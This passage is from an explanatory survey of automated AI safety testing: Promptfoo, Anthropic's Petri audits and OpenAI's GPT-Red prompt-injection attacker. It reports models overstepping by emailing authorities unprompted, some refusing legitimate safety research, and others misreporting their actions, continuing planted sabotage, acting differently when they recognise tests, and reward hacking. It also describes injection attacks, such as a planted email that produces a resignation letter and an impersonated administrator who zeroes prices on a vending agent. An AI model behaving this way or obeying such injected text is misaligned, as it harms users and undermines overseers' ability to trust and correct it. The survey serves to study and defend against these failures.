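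"Active each month" could therefore include anyone who ran one command in a month, even the command that sets up an example. The 350,000 could be everyone who has ever run a command, or it could be based on downloads. Downloads would overstate the number of users, since one developer may install the tool on several machines and an automated build may download a new copy every night. The reporting also misses some users, because security-conscious companies are probably the most likely to turn it off.

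None of these figures measures adoption, meaning routine use by an organisation. The 350,000 includes people who tried Promptfoo only once. The 130,000 excludes people who have stopped using it, but it counts individuals and doesn't separate red-teaming from ordinary quality tests. The share of the Fortune 500 does count organisations, but it doesn't show how often they run tests or how many of their products they test.

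The July claim that 40 or more of these companies ran Promptfoo in their automated production builds comes closest to showing routine use, since automated builds run routinely, but those builds may include only quality tests. A more useful figure would be the number of organisations that ran a red-team scan in, say, each of the last six months. Promptfoo probably has most of the data for this, at least for users who log in and leave reporting on.

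### A testing tool owned by a model maker

The Next Web pointed out that developers had adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that it belonged to them rather than to any one vendor. Sacra says in its investor research page *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that Promptfoo still works with everyone's models, but that a company using several of them now has a reason to buy its tests from a firm outside any model maker's platform.

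Promptfoo's results could come to favor OpenAI's models even if OpenAI didn't cheat. If OpenAI trained its models on the attacks that Promptfoo generates, they would do better on Promptfoo's tests than on attacks from elsewhere. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, expect to work closely with OpenAI and wrote that they would build their technology into its "model and infrastructure layers". Training on Promptfoo's attacks could make OpenAI's models safer, but it would also make Promptfoo less useful for comparing them with other companies' models. By default, Promptfoo also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5, to write attacks, and GPT-5 might be better at finding some models' weaknesses than others'.

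OpenAI's rivals have a further reason to be cautious about Promptfoo, because its red-team attacks come from a cloud service that OpenAI now presumably owns, although Promptfoo promises that ordinary evaluations run on the user's own machine. Promptfoo names Anthropic among its users, and in 2025 its founders said that developers of leading models used Promptfoo to test them before release.

OpenAI has responded by promising to keep building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that Promptfoo would continue to support a diverse range of models. Both promises have held so far, though only nine months have passed. Users can also read the code and replace the grader with a model of their choice, including one that runs on their own computer. If OpenAI neglected the project, other developers could continue from a copy, although the licence would not guarantee them access to the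 cloud service.

These answers are more convincing about access than about neutrality. They are even less convincing for Frontier, where OpenAI will supply both the platform companies use to build agents and the tests those agents must pass. *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells AI agents, reported soon after the announcement that no technical documentation explained how Promptfoo's tests in Frontier would treat agents built on competitors' models. Anthropic dealt with a similar worry about Petri by handing the tool to a nonprofit.

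A bias towards OpenAI's models would rarely change the shop's result, because the shop is comparing its own assistant before and after an update, against rules it wrote itself. The bias could easily matter to a company choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's, or to a regulator who receives a Promptfoo report as evidence of safety. Such users could repeat the scan with attackers and graders from different companies. If the ranking of the models changed with the attacker or the grader, they would know not to rely on it.

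## Petri and automated audits of model behaviour

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, mostly looks for bad behaviour that no attacker has provoked. Promptfoo can show the online shop whether its assistant gives away an address under pressure, while Petri can show whether the assistant lies to an ordinary customer because the shop told it to keep refunds low. A researcher testing for this by hand has to invent a company, write its emails and documents, build tools for the model to use, run the model and read the results. With Petri, language models do most of that work. Anthropic says that testing a new idea about a model's behaviour takes a few minutes of hands-on effort.

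### From a seed instruction to a scored conversation

An audit starts from a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. The seed for the shop might read: "The assistant works for a retailer that wants to keep refunds low. See whether it misleads a customer who is entitled to one." According to Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can write their own.

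A model called the auditor reads the seed, makes a plan and plays every part except the target's. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application's designer gives a model), speaks as the customer and invents tools. When the target uses one of these tools to look up an order, the auditor makes up the result, perhaps a lamp that arrived broken two days ago, and the target receives it as if it came from the shop's database.

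If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply, though Petri leaves this option off by default because many recent models no longer support it. An audit runs for up to 30 turns unless the user changes the limit.

The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including sycophancy, how concerning the behaviour was overall, and a few that record good conduct. It justifies each score in writing and cites the messages it relied on, so a person can open the highest-scoring transcripts and check the evidence. Anthropic found Petri most useful when researchers read transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores.

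Petri runs on Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models. Inspect connects each of the three roles to a model of the user's choice, runs the audits and saves the logs. Its viewer can show a conversation as the target saw it or as the auditor saw it, including the auditor's reasoning. A full run of the built-in seeds takes a few hours and costs enough that Meridian Labs advises beginners to start with a handful.

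Rollbacks complicate scoring because one audit can contain several branches with different results. Suppose the auditor tries three approaches on the shop's assistant, which lies only in the second. The assistant's score for lying would be 0 on the last branch, 1 on any branch and 1/3 averaged over branches. AISI's researchers met this problem in their own audits, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report all three figures in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. An auditor that tries more approaches will tend to raise the any-branch figure even if the assistant stays the same.

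### The pilot audit and its whistleblowers

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 with a pilot audit of 14 models on 111 seeds. The audit scored each model's overall misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, with both at about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Anthropic warned that precise comparisons were difficult because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

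Anthropic gave each model a routine job at a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to blow the whistle, and some reported what they found to outsiders without asking anyone. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models, because they often see only part of the situation and misunderstand what they do see.

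To find the cause, the researchers removed one element of the story at a time. The words that gave the model freedom to act on its own had the largest effect. Without them, GPT-5's score for whistleblowing, already the lowest of seven models, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Scores also fell, but by less, when the organisation's leaders were innocent or the wrongdoing was trivial. Even then, models sometimes tried to report an organisation for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects the models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

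Anthropic called the pilot "very provisional". Its 111 scenarios leave out many unusual situations, and the model that conducts an audit limits its quality. The averages also depend on which seeds the researchers wrote, so they are useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use. Individual transcripts, such as one in which a model emails the authorities about sugar, are still informative.

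### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or less safe in an audit than it is. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an account of Google DeepMind research, reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test. Occasionally they misbehaved because they thought the scenario was testing their ability to deceive and that they were supposed to pass.

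Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The first is an unrealistic environment, for instance a tool that returns obviously fake data or a customer who doesn't write like a customer. Better simulation can fix this. The second is the task itself. Asking a model to weaken its own monitoring gives it reason to suspect a test however convincing the details are, and removing the request would defeat the purpose of the audit.

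Version 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, aimed to make the environment more realistic in two ways. A classifier checked what the auditor was about to send and triggered a rewrite if it looked implausible. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting phrases that hinted nobody was watching, and making the opportunities to misbehave subtler and later. On Claude models, the revised seeds alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so about half of the measured awareness remained even with both changes. The figures cover only awareness that models express in their output or reasoning, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence of the effect on unexpressed awareness.

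The rate of misbehaviour stayed much the same for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Judging by the transcripts, some models seem to have missed or ignored the planted opportunities, which now came late in the conversation, among mundane material. The drop therefore doesn't show that these models would respond well if they noticed something like a forged invoice.

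The release also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, with new situations such as collusion between AI agents. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once on every target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged each transcript. That gives

181 seeds × 2 auditors × 3 judges = 1,086 scores per model.

The 1,086 scores come from 362 conversations, so they are not all independent. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly tied for the best results. Grok 4 stood out for acting without instructions and then misrepresenting what it had done when the simulated user asked.

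### Version 3.0 and Dish

Anthropic made three larger changes in May 2026. It split the auditor and the target into separate components that users can modify independently. It linked Petri to Bloom, another of its open-source tools. Bloom examines one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri samples many. If Petri found that the shop's assistant had lied once about refunds, Bloom could generate a set of tests to measure how readily it lies about them. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people outside Anthropic would regard the results as neutral. Anthropic's researchers still contribute to Petri.

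The new structure also allowed for Dish, an add-on for auditing coding agents. In ordinary Petri, the auditor makes up the target's system prompt and tools, and a capable model may notice that they look odd. Dish runs the target inside a real scaffold, such as Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, with the scaffold's own prompt and tools. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. If the target tries to open a file, for example, Dish intercepts the request and the auditor invents the contents. Dish also lets the auditor rewrite details that the scaffold adds automatically, such as the name of the working folder, when they would contradict the auditor's scenario.

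In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They showed the target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit, so a model that could not tell them apart would score about 50%. They also tested critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts four possible actions at each turn and revises each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. The copy then chooses the most realistic action. The table gives the win rates in percent.

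| Target | Petri, 149 seeds | With critique refinement | Petri, coding seeds | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

On coding seeds, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but win rates stayed below 50%. When only one method was used, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly always spotted the audit. The comparison probably overstates how often models recognise audits, since a model that has to choose between two transcripts is looking for signs of a test. Counting only the models that mention a test understates it. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* acknowledges that nobody can measure unspoken awareness directly, and that a future model might deliberately misidentify the real transcript.

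Realism also changed which faults the audits found. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 got many of its bad scores for drastic acts such as emailing a regulator. It took such steps when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits. It had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary ones, but it went along with harm that emerged gradually as part of routine work. Some of the whistleblowing in the 2025 pilot may also have depended on contrived, dramatic scenarios, though the pilot used earlier models.

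Critique refinement uses a lot of compute. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits, of 235 turns instead of 30, they found more concerning behaviour but in less realistic conversations. Developers looking for faults to fix should therefore prefer longer audits, while those who want to rely on a clean result have more reason to use the compute for realism.

### Who uses Petri

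Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and publishes the results in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. It runs an internal version with more seeds and uses the public one to compare Claude with other companies' models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on these comparisons. For that model, the auditors were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *Petri*, an online summary of the method.

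In July 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports slightly worse alignment than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse, though it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

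The same card shows how much an audit can leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its monitoring of internal use also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a fault appeared in 0.01% of conversations, an audit of 2,100 would have only a 19% chance of catching it at least once. Audits deliberately create situations that tempt the model to misbehave, which should raise that chance by an unknown amount.

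AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, then built its own scaffold on top of it. Souly and colleagues cast the target as a research assistant inside Anthropic and gave it chances to sabotage work on AI safety. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. The judge flagged some cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, for instance with research on making models less inclined to preserve themselves.

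With reasoning on, the Opus 4.5 preview said it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. AISI's scaffold made ordinary coding tasks nearly indistinguishable from real use, and the best model told them apart only 62% of the time. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests from the task itself.

A follow-up, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covered Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. Again, no model began to sabotage anything. AISI then had the models take over jobs in which an earlier model had already started sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview carried on from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user differed from its reasoning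 in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why.

Google DeepMind based its own auditing framework on Petri. *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated conversations across 17 scenarios designed to encourage sabotage. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The researchers attribute much of the misbehaviour to overeagerness, meaning Gemini pursued its goal or played its role too zealously.

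Outside these organisations, Petri's uses include an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain models to remove faults such as deception, then used Petri to check whether the repairs also worked in situations the agents had not trained for. Researchers have also used Petri as a tool in AuditBench, a benchmark for finding planted faults. It is less clear whether OpenAI uses Petri. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents for a joint exercise with OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "adversarial auditing" among its methods, but that phrase could describe many tools.

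### What a human reader catches

Anthropic tested its internal version of Petri in a blind trial. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. They ran about 2,100 audit conversations on each model. Samuel Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs, and he identified all five models correctly.

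The software alone would have exposed only one of the three models, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the judge had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but the averages and the final summary did not reveal this evidence. A single conversation scoring 10 among 2,099 that score 2 raises the average by less than 0.004. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers similarly criticised Petri for averaging complicated behaviour into a small set of numbers.

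The trial was unusually hard in one respect, because even the harmless versions behaved erratically. All three saboteurs would have stood out beside the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and a model that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit might leave no evidence for a human reader to find.

### Do the models favour their own family?

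Petri's auditor and judge are often models from the same company as the target. AISI, for instance, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit Claude models because it performed best in early trials. A judge might score models from its own family more leniently. It might also have the same weaknesses as the target, and fail to flag a misleading answer because it would have given the same one.

Using several companies' models as judges, as Petri 2.0 did, reduces the first risk. If one of three judges scores its own family 0.3 points too favourably, the average shifts by only 0.1. The 1,086 scores per model could also show whether each judge rates its own company's models better than the other two judges do, which would test for favouritism directly, but Anthropic's announcement gives only the averages. A mixed panel does less to reduce blind spots, since models from different companies may well share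 them.

Slater and colleagues had two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as coding agents. The judges came from three other model families, partly because the first choice, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often. The judges agreed moderately well about the targets' behaviour, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

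Scores for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task, depended heavily on which model conducted the audit. With Grok as auditor, the two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, the same targets scored near the bottom. Grok therefore elicited far more reward hacking from its own developer's model than GPT-5.6 did, the opposite of what favouritism would predict. This result covers one behaviour with 20 conversations per pair of auditor and target, which is too little to rule out favouritism elsewhere.

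Petri scores also depend on the material the auditor is given. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor records of the target's performance on a related benchmark, reward hacking scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper was enough to produce most of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration had the opposite effect and lowered one pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets stayed the same, so two models' Petri scores are comparable only if the auditor and its materials were also the same.

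Human labels can be used to check the judges without relying on another model. Ahlqvist and colleagues annotated 65 transcripts for evaluation awareness and found that a judge agreed with people more when it scored one dimension at a time than when it scored all of them at once, as Petri does by default. But they chose transcripts that had already been flagged for evaluation awareness, and AISI's reviewers also read cases that the judge had flagged. Such reviews catch false alarms, but finding the faults that a judge overlooks also requires reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed.

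Auditors can also overstate problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first gave an auditor higher rewards for results that Petri's judge rated as more concerning, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by including some targets with no problems to find. With this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely reported problems in harmless targets.

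## GPT-Red, OpenAI's private attack model

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI announced it on 15 July 2026 and uses it to test and train its products, but will not release it. Like Rosu and Wang's auditor, GPT-Red learned from rewards, but it trained on a far larger scale and against targets that were learning at the same time.

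### How self-play works

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Perez and colleagues' attacker could keep repeating one line of questioning because the chatbot it attacked never changed. In self-play, which chess and Go programs have long used to improve, the opponent learns too. Once the defender has learned to resist a trick, the trick no longer scores well and the attacker has to find another.

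Suppose the online shop's assistant were one of GPT-Red's opponents. Going by OpenAI's description, one round of training would look like this:

1. The training software picks a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something. Here, a customer asks the assistant to summarise the reviews of a lamp, and GPT-Red may rewrite one review.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the assistant to send the dummy customer's address to an outside server. It also sees the customer's latest message and the original review.
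3. It drafts a review and tries it on the assistant. It often gets back a full record of what the assistant did, the probabilities the assistant gave to its own words, and a judge's feedback. It revises the review as often as its limits allow and submits a final version.
4. The software checks that the attack kept to the rules. GPT-Red may not touch the shop's own instructions, for example, and an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
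5. The assistant comes across the submitted review in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the address goes out. The assistant earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still delivers the summary.
6. The software adjusts both models.

If the assistant didn't have to deliver the summary, it could protect itself by refusing to read any reviews. For jailbreaks, OpenAI scores the defender's answer by how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

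OpenAI tested the method in smaller experiments before the main run. The attacker's success rate rose, dipped when the defender learned to resist its current approach, and rose again as it found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it mainly learned to beat the one model it had practised on. On tests kept out of training, defenders that had faced a learning attacker were more robust than those that had faced a fixed model prompted to attack, even when the fixed model could test and revise its attacks.

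Even with self-play, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that the attacker had to probe each one. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that broke one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

For the main run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and set it against a range of earlier models. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

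### From varied attacks to the Atlas browser

OpenAI had been trying to stop automated attackers from repeating themselves since at least 2024. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) split the task into two steps. A language model first generated many different goals for an attacker and a way to score each one. The researchers then trained an attacker to reach those goals and rewarded it for attacks unlike its previous ones. Scoring each goal separately made it possible to train on indirect prompt injection, where no single grader covers every possible goal, from stealing a file to getting a reply in the wrong language.

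Other researchers had already trained attackers and defenders together. *Red Teaming Game* (2023) treats red-teaming as a two-player game and seeks an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. OpenAI lists this among the work most similar to GPT-Red and presents its own contribution as greater scale, with far more scenarios and opponents.

GPT-Red's closest known forerunner attacked the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. This agent reads pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf, so an instruction planted in a page can do damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that could try each attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned the agent's actions and its reasoning, the latter of which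 OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI hoped this access would keep its attacker ahead of criminals.

The Atlas attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks of this kind and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

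OpenAI then built more precursors to GPT-Red and used them in training each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper, or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

### The comparison with human testers

GPT-Red's best-known result is a comparison with human red-teamers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, while the humans succeeded in 13%. The scenarios came from a public contest and were not used to train GPT-Red.

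*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The targets were agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message.

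The human contestants and GPT-Red did not compete on equal terms. GPT-Red attacked only GPT-5.1, while the contestants could switch freely among models whose names the organisers had disguised, so they could not set out to beat GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also joined only for the second of the two main waves. Both the contestants and GPT-Red could see the conversation, knew what harm to aim for and could test an attack before submitting it. But GPT-Red's test tool could also return the target's word probabilities, and GPT-Red could write programs to try many variants at once. OpenAI does not report giving the two sides the same number of attempts or amount of time.

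It is unclear what the 13% measures, but it may be the share of saved human attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. In its paper, OpenAI calls the measure an average attack success rate and explains that it removed the human attacks from the contest's dataset and had its models write new ones. The figure is too low to be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them, because they broke even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios. It is also too high to be their success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model. OpenAI may have used the set of 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues compiled, of which only 109 had originally worked on GPT-5.1. People had developed the rest against other models, while GPT-Red adapted every attack to its target.

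OpenAI's baseline, GPT-5.5 with no special training as an attacker, is more informative. It did about as well as the human attacks when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise, so a good part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from repeated trials. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test calls. That is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show how well skilled people would do with the same tools and enough time.

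OpenAI concedes in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. It is also unclear how new GPT-Red's own discoveries are. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a class of attack that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats an outsider's conclusion as its own. Such attacks once succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. GPT-Red may have found this strategy independently, but Dziemian and colleagues found it in nearly 14,000 of the contestants' attempts, and it had the highest success rate of all the strategies they catalogued.

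### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a system in daily use. An AI agent called Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
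- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three on the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement. This is a single case, and an outside attacker would have to build the kind of closely matched simulation that GPT-Red had. Still, an attack developed in simulation succeeded against Vendy, a working product, even though GPT-Red had only partial information about its model and software.

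In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both used the same software and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

### Does the robustness carry over?

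OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to make GPT-5.6 harder to attack, by including GPT-Red's attacks in that model's training. OpenAI's sample attacks aimed at harms such as fraudulent payment instructions, stolen passwords and keys, and disabled two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026). The announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000.

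A higher share of attacks succeeded in most of the other tests, as the table shows. The fourth row comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest's scenarios | under 4% |
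| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks saved from the contest | 0% |

The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections, which the user types, so the online shop can learn little from it about instructions a stranger plants in a review. The figures for material kept out of training are more relevant. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all tasks for coding agents out of training. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the apparent failures are probably grading errors, because OpenAI found mislabelled or ambiguous cases in its tests. According to OpenAI's checks, the model did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests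 more often.

So some of the robustness carries over to new tasks and stronger attacks. But in most of these tests the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, and a different attacker might target different weaknesses.

The saved human attacks do come from elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once OpenAI had corrected one grading mistake. But one would expect almost none of them to work on any strong recent model. People wrote them for older models, and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models seldom work on strong ones. None of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Across the whole set, which consists mostly of attacks on weaker models, only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released months before OpenAI finished GPT-Red.

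Dziemian and colleagues also warn that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose developers had reported that 0% of attacks succeeded. A better test would let new attackers study GPT-5.6 and adapt their attacks to it. Contests allow this, and they have grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version, opened in October 2026, offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. The sponsors presumably expect people to find attacks that the companies' own software has missed.

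### What GPT-Red does not cover

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that it is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers keep catching things it misses. GPT-Red did have some training on these attacks, and in one example it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address on it. But its results give developers little assurance against an attacker who gradually wins an assistant's trust over 20 messages.

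The rules of GPT-Red's training game create other gaps. GPT-Red usually attacks at one point, such as a single web page or a small group of files, and someone else chooses the point and the goal. A real criminal may control several pages at once, or notice a way in that the designers never considered. GPT-Red would also miss the flawed video component that Microsoft's red team found, because it attacks what a model reads, not the ordinary software around it. Because it looks for failures under attack, it does not replace Petri's search for models that misbehave unprovoked.

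Some of OpenAI's tests also overstate the danger. In the contest's scenarios, for example, GPT-Red attacked models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product has. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers and outside firms alongside GPT-Red.

### Keeping the attacker private

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that criminals cannot use the harmful skills OpenAI deliberately trained into it. The worry is reasonable because GPT-Red writes new attacks for each target. Anyone can download garak, but most of its attacks are already public, so developers can prepare for them. GPT-Red might also work well on other companies' models, which have not been trained against it. In the contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If that pattern holds, an attack model that can break robust models is especially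 dangerous to other companies' models.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private but has published its training method and a number of sample attacks, which could help others build a similar model. However, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, told The Next Web that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". The cost of computing alone would stop most criminals but probably not a government or a rival AI company, so keeping the model private mainly delays misuse rather than preventing it permanently.

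Keeping GPT-Red private makes OpenAI's claims hard to check. Outsiders can rerun garak or Petri and compare results, but they can't run GPT-Red against Claude or Gemini, reproduce its 84% result, or find out whether GPT-5.6 is vulnerable to attacks slightly different from those GPT-Red tends to use. OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender, chose most of the tests and reported the scores. Other developers also can't use GPT-Red to harden their own models, so a shop whose assistant runs on one of those models gains nothing from it. Private tools are also harder to count, which complicates any estimate of how widely automated red-teaming has spread.

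OpenAI has options between fully releasing GPT-Red and keeping it secret. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the successful attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published the test environment but only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen but had not worked on any closed model. OpenAI could share GPT-Red's attacks in a similar way, or let one of the two institutes run GPT-Red under supervision and publish the success rates. The institute could then test GPT-5.6 and its competitors with the same attacker, without GPT-Red leaving OpenAI's computers.

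## Dreadnode's agent that plans its own tests

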